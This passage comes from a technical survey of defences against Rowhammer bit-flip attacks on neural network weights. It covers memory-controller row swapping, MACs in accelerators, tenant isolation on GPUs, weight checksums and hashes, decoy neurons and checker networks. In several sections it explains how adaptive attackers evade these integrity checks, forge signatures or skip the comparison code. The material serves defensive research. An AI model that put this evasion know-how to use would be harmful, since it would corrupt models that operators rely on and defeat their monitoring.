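This design has no counter, so the controller has to swap every critical row in each period, whether or not anyone is hammering it, which limits how many rows it can cover. Zhou and colleagues assume a threshold of 4,800 openings. If one opening takes about 50 nanoseconds, the attacker needs 240 microseconds, and in that time the controller could make fewer than 900 swaps per bank even if the bank did nothing else. An 8-bit ResNet-18 fills about 1,400 rows of 8 kilobytes, or 90 in each of 16 banks, and swapping all of them would take about a tenth of the bank's time. For a model that small, it might hardly be necessary to identify the critical rows. A language model with seven billion 8-bit weights would fill more than 50,000 rows in each bank,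 and the controller could swap only a small fraction of them, so the protection would depend on which rows were chosen.

To make that choice, the defender runs progressive bit search on a copy of the model until accuracy collapses, records the flipped bits, restores them, and searches again with those bits excluded. More rounds give a longer list. The defender must also know which DRAM rows hold the listed weights and repeat the search for every new model.

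Zhou and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, with circuit models and a simulated 32-gigabyte DDR4 memory. The additions take up about 0.02% of the chip area, need no extra memory or retraining, and don't change clean accuracy. A protected ResNet-20 stayed at 91.71% on CIFAR-10 through 1,150 attempted flips, while 20 flips cut the unprotected version to 10.90%. This is weak evidence of how well the swapping works, because the 1,150 bits were the ones under protection and the test assumed that every swap succeeds. They also estimate that an attacker would need about 1,200 days to break through at a threshold of 4,000 openings, against about 900 for SHADOW, an earlier defense that shuffles rows.

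The more informative test used an adaptive attacker who knows which bits are protected and looks for others. On a VGG-11, this attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage when 8,000 bits were protected instead of 2,000. With 24,000 protected, the flips still available to the attacker did no more harm than random ones. Zhou and colleagues describe 24,000 as about 4% of the model's bits, but the true share is well under 1%, because the network has millions of 8-bit weights.

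Both the defender and this attacker used an untargeted search. A targeted attack such as TA-LBF may need to flip bits that are not on the defender's list, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. The scheme also needs new controller instructions, a random number generator and changes to the DRAM chip's input and output circuits, so it cannot be added to existing machines.

### Signing memory in the accelerator

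An accelerator, a chip built for neural network calculations, can also detect and reject changed data without preventing the flips themselves. Its memory hardware computes a message authentication code (MAC) for each block as it writes the block to DRAM, and checks the MAC when it reads the block back. With a 64-bit MAC, a corrupted block has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing the check, however many bits have flipped, whereas SECDED can fail after three flips.

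In *SeDA* (2025), the hardware computes the MAC over the data, the block's address and a version number. Including the address prevents an attacker from substituting a valid block from elsewhere in memory. The version number, a counter that goes up with every write, is meant to prevent replay, in which an attacker who controls the memory restores an old block together with its old, still valid MAC. But the counters are usually too numerous to keep on the chip, so they sit in the same untrusted memory, where an attacker could restore an old counter too. The standard remedy is a tree of hashes in which each node holds a hash of the nodes below it and the root stays on the chip. Restoring an old value then causes a mismatch somewhere between that value and the root.

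Each read may then require several more, for the MAC, the counter and the levels of the tree. *MGX* (2020) puts the slowdown from such general-purpose schemes at 20 to 30% on accelerators, and more where memory bandwidth is scarce. A CPU can't easily avoid this overhead, because its programs write small pieces of data to unpredictable addresses and each piece needs its own counter.

Neural networks access memory in a much more regular pattern. Software usually lays out the whole calculation before it starts, so the accelerator can work out how many times it has written each block and doesn't need to store the count. The accelerator only reads weights during inference, so one version number can serve for the entire model. MGX generates the version numbers on the chip, which makes the tree unnecessary, and computes each MAC over a large object. In the MGX experiments, encryption and integrity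 checking together had almost no effect on speed or memory traffic.

Larger blocks also save space. A 64-bit MAC takes up 12.5% as much memory as the data if it covers 64 bytes, but only 1.6% if it covers 512 bytes. *GuardNN* (2020) matches its blocks to the 512-byte chunks that its prototype accelerator writes. *Seculator* (2022) points out that the next layer must then read the data in the same order, which doesn't suit modern image networks because their order differs from layer to layer. This is probably less of a problem for weights, since the operator can arrange them in advance.

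A MAC can detect corrupted data but not repair it, so an attacker can still cause disruption. It also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables and overwrites the weights with ordinary memory writes, unless the hardware uses a separate key for each program. *GPUBreach* therefore recommends MACs on the page tables, which would expose the tampering before the attacker gained access.

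These accelerators are research designs. Commercial GPUs offer confidential computing, in which a customer verifies the card before trusting it with data. This check, called attestation, compares measurements of the device with reference values. NVIDIA has warned that attestation can fail on some Hopper cards after a repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel, because the repair changes those measurements. Attestation covers the state of the device, so it would not detect a bit flip in weights that the customer loads afterwards. A successful attestation also doesn't show that the card checks the contents of its memory on every read, beyond ECC.

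### Who shares the card, and what the card can reach

The GPUThor researchers advise operators not to share a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust each other, The Next Web reports. Keeping these tenants on separate GPUs rules out the most direct attack, in which another tenant's program hammers memory rows next to those holding the model.

It matters even when programs take turns on the card, because their data can stay in its memory together. *GPUBreach* demonstrated this on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. A program that shared the card with a PyTorch model gained access to all of the card's memory and changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The model's accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were intact, so a check on them alone would have missed the attack. This access also let the attacker copy a language model's weights.

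Cloud providers can separate tenants within shared memory too. Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues describe *Siloz*, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) that uses isolated regions of a server's main memory to stop one virtual machine from flipping another's bits. Doing this on a GPU would need the cooperation of NVIDIA, whose driver controls where data goes, and an accurate map of the physical rows. Hu and colleagues found that the rows on either side of a victim could be up to seven places away in the apparent numbering, so leaving a gap of one or two rows by address might not keep tenants apart.

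A GPU with one customer is exposed to much the same risk as a shared one if it runs outside code next to the model. The Next Web gives the examples of downloaded models, packages that a training script installs and AI agents working in a sandbox.

The IOMMU shields the host computer from the card, and Hu and colleagues showed why a host needs it. After one flip in a page table, their program could change the field that marks whether an address is in GPU or CPU memory, which let it read and write all of the host's memory. Once they had found a usable flip, this took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that Hu and colleagues later said turning on the IOMMU helps.

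*GPUBreach* took over a host even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the card is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver on the host trusts. The attack also works on a single-user machine. The paper recommends that the driver check everything it receives from the card before using it. NVIDIA's August guidance, as OSG relays it, suggests data center products where an operator needs more assurance.

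The IOMMU may protect the host, but it doesn't protect the weights, which are on the card, on the same side of the IOMMU as the attacker. The operator's choice of which programs to allow on the card matters more for the model.

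## How do checksums and hashes find a changed weight while the model runs?

A developer can sign a model file cryptographically, so that anyone who loads it can verify that it is the file the developer released. The software checks the signature once, while it copies the weights into memory. A Rowhammer flip comes later and changes only the copy in DRAM, so verifying the file on disk again would find nothing wrong. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *SILK* that hardware that verifies a model at loading doesn't guarantee its integrity during inference either.

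Detecting a flip requires checking the weights in memory while the model runs. The checks must be frequent enough to catch flips in time and add little enough overhead that operators will leave them on. The signed file is still useful as a clean copy for repairing the model.

### RADAR: a two-bit sum for each group

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, first looked at which bits an attacker chooses. They ran progressive bit search 100 times on each of two 8-bit classifiers, with ten flips per run. On ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips hit a most significant bit, and on the larger ResNet-18, 913 did. The flips were also scattered, so a small group of weights rarely contained more than one. A checker built for this attack can therefore ignore most of the bits. RADAR works in six steps:

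1. The defender divides each layer into groups of weights that lie far apart in memory, which is called interleaving. With 128 weights in groups of 16, the first group holds weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The spacing can stay secret and can differ from layer to layer.
2. A secret 16-bit key for each layer masks the weights. A weight whose key bit is 0 enters the sum as its negative, and the others enter unchanged.
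3. The masked sum M gives a two-bit signature: S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.
4. Before deployment, the defender computes these golden signatures and stores them in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot reach them.
5. During inference, the software recomputes each group's signature from the weights that arrive from DRAM and compares it with the golden one.
6. If the two differ, the software sets every weight in the group to zero and carries on.

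Flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight, and therefore M, by exactly 128, which always reverses S_B. Two such flips in a group change M by either 256, which reverses S_A, or zero, which leaves both S_A and S_B unchanged.

For example, a group might have the weights 5, −12, 20 and 7 and the key 1, 0, 1, 1, so −12 enters the masked sum as +12. S_A comes first in the signatures below.

| State of the group | Weights | Plain sum | Signature | Masked sum | Signature |
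|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5, −12, 20, 7 | 20 | 00 | 44 | 00 |
| One top-bit flip | −123, −12, 20, 7 | −108 | 11 | −84 | 11 |
| Two opposite top-bit flips | −123, 116, 20, 7 | 20 | 00 | −212 | 10 |

Both the plain sum and the masked sum detect the single flip. The two opposite flips cancel in the plain sum, but the mask gives them the same sign, so the masked sum changes by 256 and S_A reverses.

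Masking still misses some pairs of flips. Opposite flips cancel when the key gives both weights the same sign, and flips in the same direction, which a plain sum always catches, cancel when the key gives the weights opposite signs. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in one group therefore go undetected half the time. Masking still helps, because an attacker without the key can't tell which pairs will cancel. But a 16-bit key has to repeat within a group of 512 weights. If it cycles, weights 16 places apart in the group always get the same sign, and opposite flips in them cancel under every key. Only the secret grouping would then protect against such a pair.

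On an ImageNet ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 96% of the flips made by progressive bit search. It is much less likely to miss a whole attack than a single flip. When Li and colleagues made ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights, RADAR, using groups of 32 weights, missed the attack in about one of every 100,000 rounds.

Ten flips had cut the accuracy of this ResNet-18 from 69.79% to 0.18%. Zeroing the failed groups brought it back to 66.33% with 128 weights per group, and to 60.69% with 512. Li and colleagues claim more than 69% in their abstract, but none of their results for ten flips reach it. Zeroing larger groups removes more healthy weights, but larger groups need fewer signatures. They preferred groups of 512, which need 5.6 KB of storage. On a simulated eight-core processor, RADAR with interleaving added 1.83% to the inference time of ResNet-18 and 5.27% to that of ResNet-20.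 A cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum for data transmission, took about five times as long as RADAR on ResNet-18 and needed 36.4 KB.

Zeroing can also lower accuracy. With groups of 512, accuracy fell nine percentage points after ten flips, even though RADAR caught nearly all of them. An attacker who knows that RADAR zeroes groups could look for those whose removal lowers accuracy most, though Li and colleagues did not test this. Reloading clean weights would avoid these losses, but RADAR uses zeroing because reloading interrupts the service.

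### HASHTAG: one byte for a sensitive layer

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, save time by checking only the layers that an attacker is most likely to choose. To rank the layers, they estimate how much the loss would change if a weight p changed sign. The weight would move by 2p, so the change is roughly 2p times the gradient of the loss, and the sensitivity score is

S(p) = (p × ∂L/∂p)²

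One backward pass through the network gives this score for every weight. A layer's score is the average of its five most sensitive weights' scores, because the attack rarely hit one layer more than about five times. The defender hashes only the layers with the highest scores.

The hash is an old and simple one, the Pearson hash. It uses a table T that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The software goes through the layer's 8-bit weights x₁, x₂, … in a secret order and updates a running value h:

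hᵢ = T[hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ]

Here ⊕ is XOR, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The last value of h is the layer's 8-bit signature.

If only one weight in a layer, xₘ, has changed, the layer's signature always changes too. The running value before xₘ is still correct, so XORing it with a different byte gives a different number. T never maps two numbers to the same entry, so hₘ is wrong. Every later weight is intact, and each later step again turns different inputs into different outputs, so the final signature is wrong too.

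Now suppose that a later weight xₙ has changed as well, to x̃ₙ. Just before it the running value is h̃ₙ₋₁ instead of hₙ₋₁. The signature comes out right only if

h̃ₙ₋₁ ⊕ x̃ₙ = hₙ₋₁ ⊕ xₙ

Only one of the 256 possible values of x̃ₙ satisfies this equation. An attacker who cannot compute the running value has a probability of about 1/256, or 0.4%, of picking it. The probability is the same for three or more changed weights, since the last one must restore the correct value. If the attacker changes several weights in each of k hashed layers, the changes go undetected only if all k signatures match by chance, which has a probability of (1/256)ᵏ. Random changes to a stream of 1,000 numbers went undetected at the predicted rate of 0.004.

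The derivation assumes that the attacker doesn't know the secret order. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that the order protects the signature even if the table leaks. But if the defender chooses only the order in which to read the layer's dimensions, as in their illustration, a convolution layer with four dimensions has just 24 possible orders. Keeping the table secret too would be safer.

Progressive bit search attacked each of six classifiers 50 times. Hashing one layer was enough to detect every attack on VGG-11 and AlexNet, two layers were enough for ResNet-20 and ResNet-18, and three for ResNet-34. MobileNetV2 needed five, as three layers caught only 96.2% of attacks. There were no false alarms, because intact weights always give the same hash. Each hashed layer needs 257 bytes, one for the hash and 256 for the table. On a small embedded board, the check took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds,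 less than 1% of the time for one inference on the board's GPU.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar also report that HASHTAG is at least 175 times faster than RADAR when each check is measured as a share of inference time. Much of that ratio comes from the difference in baseline inference times. ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds on their CPU and 3.3 seconds on the processor that Li and colleagues simulated, so the same check would appear to take a much smaller share on the slower machine. HASHTAG also skipped most of the layers.

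### Hashing everything, or only the sensitive weights

A year earlier, Liu, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators*, proposed encoding only the sensitive weights. Their detector also tries to tell malicious patterns of flips from random errors that do little harm, so unlike an exact hash, it can miss attacks or raise false alarms by misjudging a pattern. In the results that Javaheripi and Koushanfar quote for comparison, it detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20, with 12% false positives and 47 KB of storage. On ResNet-34 it detected all attacks, with 4% false positives and 302 KB of storage.

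*ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) hashes every layer on the GPU after each inference and releases the answer only if all the hashes match the stored correct ones, called golden signatures. It uses no secret key and keeps the golden signatures in ordinary memory next to the weights. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker using Rowhammer is still very unlikely to make a stored hash match altered weights. Changing one input bit changes about half the bits of a good hash, so the attacker would have to flip many stored bits, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. But a hash fits inside one memory row, and they cite earlier work showing that the cells of a row all flip in the same direction. For SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash of 256 bits, they put the attacker's chance at 1 in 2¹²⁷.

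The argument is weaker for the hash they used in the end, the 64-bit xxHash. The chance would be about 1 in 2³¹ by the same arithmetic, and because xxHash needs no key, an attacker could search offline for flips that lead to a reachable hash value. The attacker would still need about twenty or more weak cells at exact positions within eight bytes. GPUThor lists at most three flips in 16 bytes, so the attack looks infeasible with Rowhammer, though perhaps not for someone who can aim faults at individual cells.

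Guo and colleagues chose xxHash for its speed. On a desktop GPU, SHA-256 took 164 milliseconds to check VGG-11, whose inference takes 21. With xxHash the check took 22 milliseconds, still longer than the inference itself. Hashing is slow on a GPU because each step needs the result of the one before, so they split each layer into chunks, hashed the chunks in parallel, and then hashed the list of results. If the layer has n blocks and c chunks, the number of steps is

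(n/c − 1) + (c − 1)

which is smallest when c = √n. A layer of 10,000 blocks then takes 198 steps instead of 9,999. This reduced the check on VGG-11 to 0.37 milliseconds, or 1.76% of the inference time.

They did not report SHA-256 with the same tree. If the tree sped up SHA-256 as much as it sped up xxHash, about 60 times, the check would take almost 3 milliseconds, or 13% of inference time. That might be acceptable where the stronger hash matters.

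*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) also argues for fast hashes without cryptographic strength, because flips change only a few bits. The hashes protect the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results that a language model keeps for text it has already processed. Checks on the weights don't cover this cache. The paper proposes hashing each block when the server stores it, checking the hash at every reuse, and recomputing the block if the hash has changed.

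### Short checksums and keyed signatures

A MAC depends on a secret key and, unlike these checks, is equally strong whichever bits the attacker flips. Changed data pass a t-bit MAC with probability 1 in 2ᵗ. One reference design by Qi and colleagues uses a 128-bit MAC for each 8 KB of 4-bit weights. They assumed that the device locks the key after 64 failures, which gives a forger about a 1 in 2¹²² chance of succeeding before the lock.

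The limit on attempts matters much more for a short signature. Against an 8-bit hash, the probability that at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds is about 22%. Each failure raises an alarm, but that helps little if the operator's software reloads the weights each time and continues.

| Scheme | Signature | Chance of missing one changed weight | Chance of missing several | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
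| RADAR | 2 bits per group of up to 512 weights | 0 for a top-bit flip, about 1/2 for the next bit, more for lower bits | 1/2 for two top-bit flips in one group | 1.8% to 5.3%, simulated |
| HASHTAG | 8 bits per chosen layer | 0 in a hashed layer | About 1/256 in a hashed layer | Under 1% |
| ModelShield | 64 bits per layer | Negligible | Negligible unless the attacker searches for a match | Under 2% |
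| MAC in hardware | 128 bits per 8 KB | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 3.1% in the slowest test, simulated |

The MAC in the table needs special circuits like those in other accelerator designs. It also has to hold back 32 KB of data until the check is complete. Shorter blocks reduce the wait, but a 64-bit MAC for every 256 bytes adds 3.1% to memory traffic. Qi and colleagues instead hide short keyed checks in the lowest bits of the weights, choosing those bits during quantization so that later weights can compensate for the error. In simulation, reading the weights of a small language model took 0.41% longer with their scheme, compared with 1.95% for a similar MAC design. But their scheme needs more circuitry, with the checking hardware taking up a quarter of their small accelerator.

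### Attackers who know the checker

The detection rates for RADAR and HASHTAG were measured on attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. An adaptive attacker would start with the bits that a checksum covers poorly. RADAR's two-bit signature misses about half of the flips in the second-highest bits of the weights, because each flip changes M by only 64. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who uses only those bits needs around 30 flips instead of ten to do comparable damage to ResNet-20. A third signature bit catches these flips. The attacker could then target the next lower bit, but each step down halves how much a flip changes the weight.

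Flips that cancel each other are harder to detect. Li and colleagues tested an attacker that made ten flips in the opposite direction in addition to the usual ten. Detection on ResNet-20 dropped sharply when the groups consisted of neighboring weights, and interleaving restored it to about its usual level. This attacker did not know the grouping. Secret grouping also helped in *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), which hides the check bits of an error-correcting code inside the weights so that it can repair flips as well as report them. After 500 flips from progressive bit search, between 9 and 49 blocks could not be repaired when each block held neighboring weights. When a secret key assigned the weights to blocks, all blocks could be repaired in five of six settings.

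Hosseini, Liu and colleagues, in *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, ran the most demanding test, in which the attacker knows the exact groups. LIMA is a checksum with no separate signature. Before deployment, the defender changes some weights by one step so that the two highest bits of each group's sum equal its two lowest bits. Any flip that breaks this equality is detectable, and the adjustment cost at most 0.42 percentage points of accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues tried three ways around it on ResNet-18, where an attacker limited to two flips per memory page needs 14.2 flips to break the unprotected model:

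- Flipping only lower bits took more than 200 flips, and LIMA still detected the attack, because enough low-order changes carry over into the top bits of the sum.
- Flipping the same bit of two weights in opposite directions took 251.5 flips with groups of about 140 weights, and LIMA missed the attack.
- Flipping a top bit together with the matching low bit took 104.5 flips with the same groups, and LIMA missed this attack too.

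With groups of seven to nine weights, both kinds of paired attack failed. All three methods failed when the attacker could flip only one bit per page. However, Hosseini and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if accuracy fell to 0.1%. By the time they stopped the unsuccessful attempts, the attacks on lower bits had still reduced accuracy from 69% to about 0.39%, and the attacks on matching bits had reduced it to 0.5%. An operator would consider both models ruined. Some hardware may also allow more than one flip per page. GPUThor measured densities equivalent to between 0.3 and 1.4 flips per 4,096 bytes, so two weak cells in a page would not be unusual on the worst cards.

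Detectors that check only some layers are the easiest to evade. Hosseini and colleagues built one, apparently using the scheme of Liu, Wen and Wang, that puts watermarks in the one or two layers where flips usually cluster. Avoiding the protected layers barely raised the number of flips an attacker needed, from 22.6 on an unprotected model to 22.8 with one layer protected and 23.0 with two.

HASHTAG probably has the same problem. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers they hash, but they tested only the standard search, which has no reason to avoid those layers. Their perfect detection rates show that the sensitivity score predicts which layers that search will target, but not what happens when an attacker targets other layers. Hashing every layer would close the gap, but the overhead would grow with the size of the model. *SilentStriker* (2025), which presents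 an attack on language models, describes the overhead of scanning billions of weights as prohibitive.

### The gap between two checks

An attacker can also exploit the time between checks. Yao and colleagues used Rowhammer to reduce a model to guessing within minutes, so a monitor that runs once an hour could leave users with wrong answers for most of that hour. Li and colleagues cite this attack as a way around periodic checks. Checking at every inference leaves the attacker much less time, because a flip that lands too early reveals the attack.

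A check just before each inference still leaves a short gap in which a bit may flip before the layer uses the weight. RADAR is meant to close this gap by checking weights after they reach the processor's cache. Interleaving complicates this, because a group of 512 weights spaced 512 apart spans 256 KB, four times the size of the larger cache in the simulated processor. Either the layer has to use some weights before the check on their group is complete, or the processor has to read them from DRAM again afterward.

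ModelShield avoids the problem by checking after the inference and holding back the answer until then. An attacker could evade the check only by flipping the bits back before it runs, which isn't possible in a cell that flips in only one direction. Similarly, the accelerator designed by Qi and colleagues may begin calculations on partly verified data, but it releases no result from the chip until the full check has passed. LIMA has a longer gap because it checks between inferences, at intervals the operator chooses, so flips in a group that has already passed go unnoticed until the next round.

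### Keeping the checker out of reach

Every scheme must keep the attacker from changing the golden signatures or the code that compares them. Li and colleagues store their signatures in on-chip memory, as do Javaheripi and Koushanfar, and a few kilobytes fit there easily. But an ordinary program on a server usually cannot control what stays in the processor's cache, so without special hardware the signatures will probably end up in DRAM. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that a few kilobytes are hard to hit with Rowhammer even there. A flip that did hit a golden signature would cause a false alarm, and RADAR would then zero a group of unchanged weights.

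The defenses must also keep their secrets from being read. An intruder who controls a GPU's page tables, as in GPUThor and GPUBreach, can read a mask or a hash table from the card's memory, compute valid signatures for the corrupted weights and store them. ModelShield's hash has no key, so the intruder doesn't need to find a secret. Only a key that never enters the card's memory would prevent this attack.

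The code that checks the signatures is a larger target than the signatures themselves. Chen and colleagues flipped every bit in the code of 13 compiled classifiers, one at a time, and found that on average 2.88% of the bits could each reduce the model to guessing. Using 8-bit weights did not help, because the flips did not change the weights. In one of their examples, a flip skips a signature comparison by turning an earlier instruction into one that exits the function.

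Their own defense, BITSHIELD, ties the monitor to the code it runs in. BITSHIELD masks certain numbers that the monitor's calculation needs, and the checksum of the code is the key that unmasks them. If an attacker flips a bit in the code, the checksum changes, and the monitor works with the wrong numbers and raises an alarm. The check therefore doesn't depend on a single comparison that an attacker could skip. BITSHIELD stopped 97.51% of attempts by attackers who knew its design. It added 2.47% to the running time on average.

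## Can planted weights, activations or outputs reveal that weights have changed?

Checksums and hashes have to read every weight they protect, but other detectors read only a few weights or none. A defender can plant decoy weights that a gradient-guided attacker will probably choose, and check only those. The defender can also monitor the network's outputs or the activations between its layers. These methods mostly work well against attacks that ruin accuracy. An attack that changes the output only for chosen inputs is much harder to notice from the network's behavior.

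### How decoys attract a gradient search

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes a number, its activation, to the next layer. The gradient of a weight is a product of two terms:

∂L/∂w = o × δ

Here o is the activation that the weight multiplies, and δ is how fast the loss changes with the sum that the weight feeds into. Doubling a neuron's activation doubles the gradient of every weight it feeds, if nothing else changes. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses this to draw progressive bit search to a few neurons, called honey neurons after the honeypots that computer security teams use to lure intruders.

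The quicker of their two methods needs no training. The defender multiplies the neuron's activation by a factor γ, between 1.1 and 3 in the experiments, and divides the weights it feeds by the same factor. In the intact model the two changes cancel. If a flip then changes a stored weight by Δw, the result is

(w/γ + Δw) × (γ × o) = w × o + γ × Δw × o

so the flip does γ times as much damage as it would have done before. For example, suppose a weight of 40 multiplies an activation of 1, and γ is 2. The model now stores 20 and multiplies it by 2, which still gives 40. Flipping the top bit turns 20 into −108, and the product falls by 256. In the original model the same flip would have lowered it by 128.

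With 8-bit weights the cancellation is only approximate, because the divided weights must be rounded and the smallest may become zero. The drop in clean accuracy ranged from 0.1 percentage points for ResNet-20 to 1.9 for MobileNet-V2. The second method fine-tunes the model with an extra loss term that pulls the chosen activations toward γ times their old values. It reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points and needs training data, so it has no clear advantage over the first.

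In a convolutional layer, where many neurons share the same weights, the decoy is a whole channel. Its weights are spread across the next layer's filters, and so usually across several memory pages, which helps against Rowhammer attackers who can flip only one bit per page. Liu and colleagues picked the decoys at random, usually in ten layers, and used less than 1% of the neurons in most models. They kept γ small so that the decoys would not all be the most active neurons in their layers.

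### Checking the decoys and repairing them

During inference, the software adds up the decoy weights in each filter and compares the total with a stored value. If the totals differ, it overwrites those weights with a clean copy from protected memory. The copy for ResNet-34 takes up 99 KB, about 0.5% of the model.

Liu and colleagues attacked each of six 8-bit models 50 times with each of three methods: progressive bit search, DeepHammer with one flip per page, and T-BFA, a targeted attack that makes a model classify images of one class as another. The check detected every attack, since one flip in a decoy is enough to trigger it. Repair brought accuracy to within three percentage points of the original in about 90% of the runs with progressive bit search and T-BFA, and in 85% with DeepHammer.

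Repair often works even though some flips remain. In one attack on VGG-16, 10 of the 13 flips hit decoys, and restoring those weights raised accuracy from 10.65% to 90.31%, compared with 91.3% before the attack. The attacker's search chooses each flip for the damage it adds to that of earlier flips, so undoing the first few removes most of the harm. But the method does not check the other weights. *Crossfire* (2025) objects that it therefore cannot certify that the model is back in its original state, and that the operator has to evaluate the model again after a repair.

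The decoy check added between 1.1% and 9.7% to inference time, with the highest figure for the smallest model. Checking every weight may take about as long as checking the half a percent that the decoy check covers. ModelShield, which hashes every layer on the GPU, added 1.76% for VGG-11, while the decoy check added 1.4% for the larger VGG-16, though the comparison is rough because the machines differed. The stronger argument for decoys is probably that they allow quick repair from a small clean copy.

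Decoys also make the model easier to break if the check fails, for example because an attacker first disables it by flipping a bit in its code. With decoys, DeepHammer needed 5 flips instead of 16 on ResNet-20, and 22 instead of 41 on VGG-16. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) reports that training can offset some of this. With the same number of decoys, its models needed twice as many flips before accuracy fell by 10%.

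### Attackers who avoid the decoys

Liu and colleagues also tested four attackers who knew how the decoys worked but not where they were. All four were limited to one flip per page, as DeepHammer is.

| Attack | Flips on VGG-16 | Flips on ResNet-34 | Successful repairs, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHammer, no decoys | 41 | 11 | – |
| DeepHammer, with decoys | 22 | 8 | 85% |
| Skip the bits with the top 2% of gradients | 75 | 16 | 76% |
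| Skip the 5% most active neurons | 80 | 18 | 75% |
| Attack only the 5% most active neurons | 62 | 13 | 82% |
| Run the search 50 times and skip neurons it hits repeatedly | 60 | 12 | 81% |

The check still detected every attack. But on ResNet-34, an attacker avoiding likely decoys needed hardly more flips than it took to break the undefended model, so these attacks fail only because at least one flip still hits a decoy. When the attacker skipped the top 10% of gradients instead of the top 2%, three models each took at least twelve times as many flips to break as without decoys, and detection remained at 100%.

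An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them all and go undetected by the check. To counter this, Liu and colleagues turn every neuron in the most sensitive layers into a decoy, and halve the activations of other sensitive neurons so that flips in their weights do less damage. On ResNet-20, an attacker who avoided both groups needed 82 to 243 flips instead of 14, depending on how many neurons the defender had altered.

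Liu and colleagues describe this fully informed attacker as often impractical. That seems optimistic for services that run public pretrained models, because anyone with both the public and the deployed weights can look for groups of weights that have shrunk by the same factor. An attacker with only the public weights may be a bigger problem. That copy contains no decoys, so flips chosen by searching it would land in the deployed model's decoys only by chance. When Liu and colleagues monitored random neurons instead of decoys, they had to cover at least half of the neurons to detect 90% of attacks, whereas the decoys in that network made up only 2.8%. Their attackers all searched the modified model, so the 100% detection rate doesn't cover this case.

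The tests also leave out attacks that use no gradients, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) introduces one that flips sign bits and fully or largely evades the defenses it was tested against. Such attacks favor large weights, so they would be less likely to target the decoys, which are smaller because they have been divided by γ. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) concludes that decoys cannot detect bit flips in the compiled code, which leave every weight intact.

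### Comparing answers with a smaller network

Wrong answers may be detectable without checking the weights. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) runs a small checker network next to the main one. If both choose the same class, the system accepts the answer. If they differ, the main network processes the input again, and the system accepts the second answer even if it still differs from the checker's. The design is meant for transient faults, which affect one run and are gone by the next, whether radiation or an attacker causes them.

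The checker has to be cheap but also agree with the main network most of the time, because every disagreement costs another full run. If each layer of the checker has a fraction α of the main network's neurons, the checker needs about α² of its computation. Li and colleagues found that the share of inputs on which the two agree is roughly b − a/α, where a and b are constants fitted to measurements. The extra computation is therefore

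α² + (1 − b + a/α)

which is smallest at α = ∛(a/2). On CIFAR-10, a was 0.003 and the best α was about 0.11. The checker itself then adds only about 1%. Most of the 9% overhead comes from repeating runs on inputs where nothing went wrong.

Li and colleagues reduce these false alarms in two ways. They train the checker to imitate the main network's outputs, including its mistakes, and they let it merge easily confused classes, such as cats and dogs, into one class of pets. A fault that changes the main network's output from cat to dog then no longer causes a disagreement.

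Disagreements exposed 97.85% of the misclassifications caused by progressive bit search on CIFAR-10, with 9% overhead, and 99.98% on Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, with 37% overhead. Random flips were harder to detect, with 76% and 83% exposed, because they change the network's internal values less.

These figures count disagreements, not corrected answers, which matters a lot for Rowhammer. Li and colleagues assume that the same fault won't occur in two runs in a row, because an attacker needs minutes to prepare. But a flipped weight in DRAM stays flipped until someone reloads it, so the second run would usually give the same wrong answer, and the system would accept it. To correct the answer, the system would need to reload the weights before the second run.

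An operator could also track how often the networks disagree. On CIFAR-10 they disagree on about 8% of ordinary images. If an attack reduced the main network to guessing, they would disagree on about 90%, and the operator would notice within a few dozen images. Northeastern University's *HammerDodger* also monitors outputs, using the raw scores that determine a classifier's answer.

A stealthy targeted attack barely changes the disagreement rate, because the main network behaves as before on almost every input. The checker may well classify the target image correctly, but one more disagreement is hard to notice among the 8% that occur anyway. An attacker with a copy of the checker can avoid even that disagreement by choosing an image that the checker already misclassifies and steering the main network to the same wrong class. Li and colleagues considered this very difficult, since the attacker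 would have to recognize a suitable input as it arrived and inject the fault before the run ended. With a lasting flip, however, the attacker can choose the image days in advance. If the checker merges cats and dogs into one class, a targeted attack that moves cats to dogs would also never cause a disagreement.

### Counters on the activations

The simplest check on a network's internal values records the normal range of activations in each layer and raises an alarm when a value falls more than 10% outside it. When Li and colleagues tried this for comparison, it caught 99% of misclassifications on CIFAR-100 after a progressive bit search attack, 44% on CIFAR-10 and almost none on two other datasets. Flips in 8-bit weights often leave every activation within its usual range.

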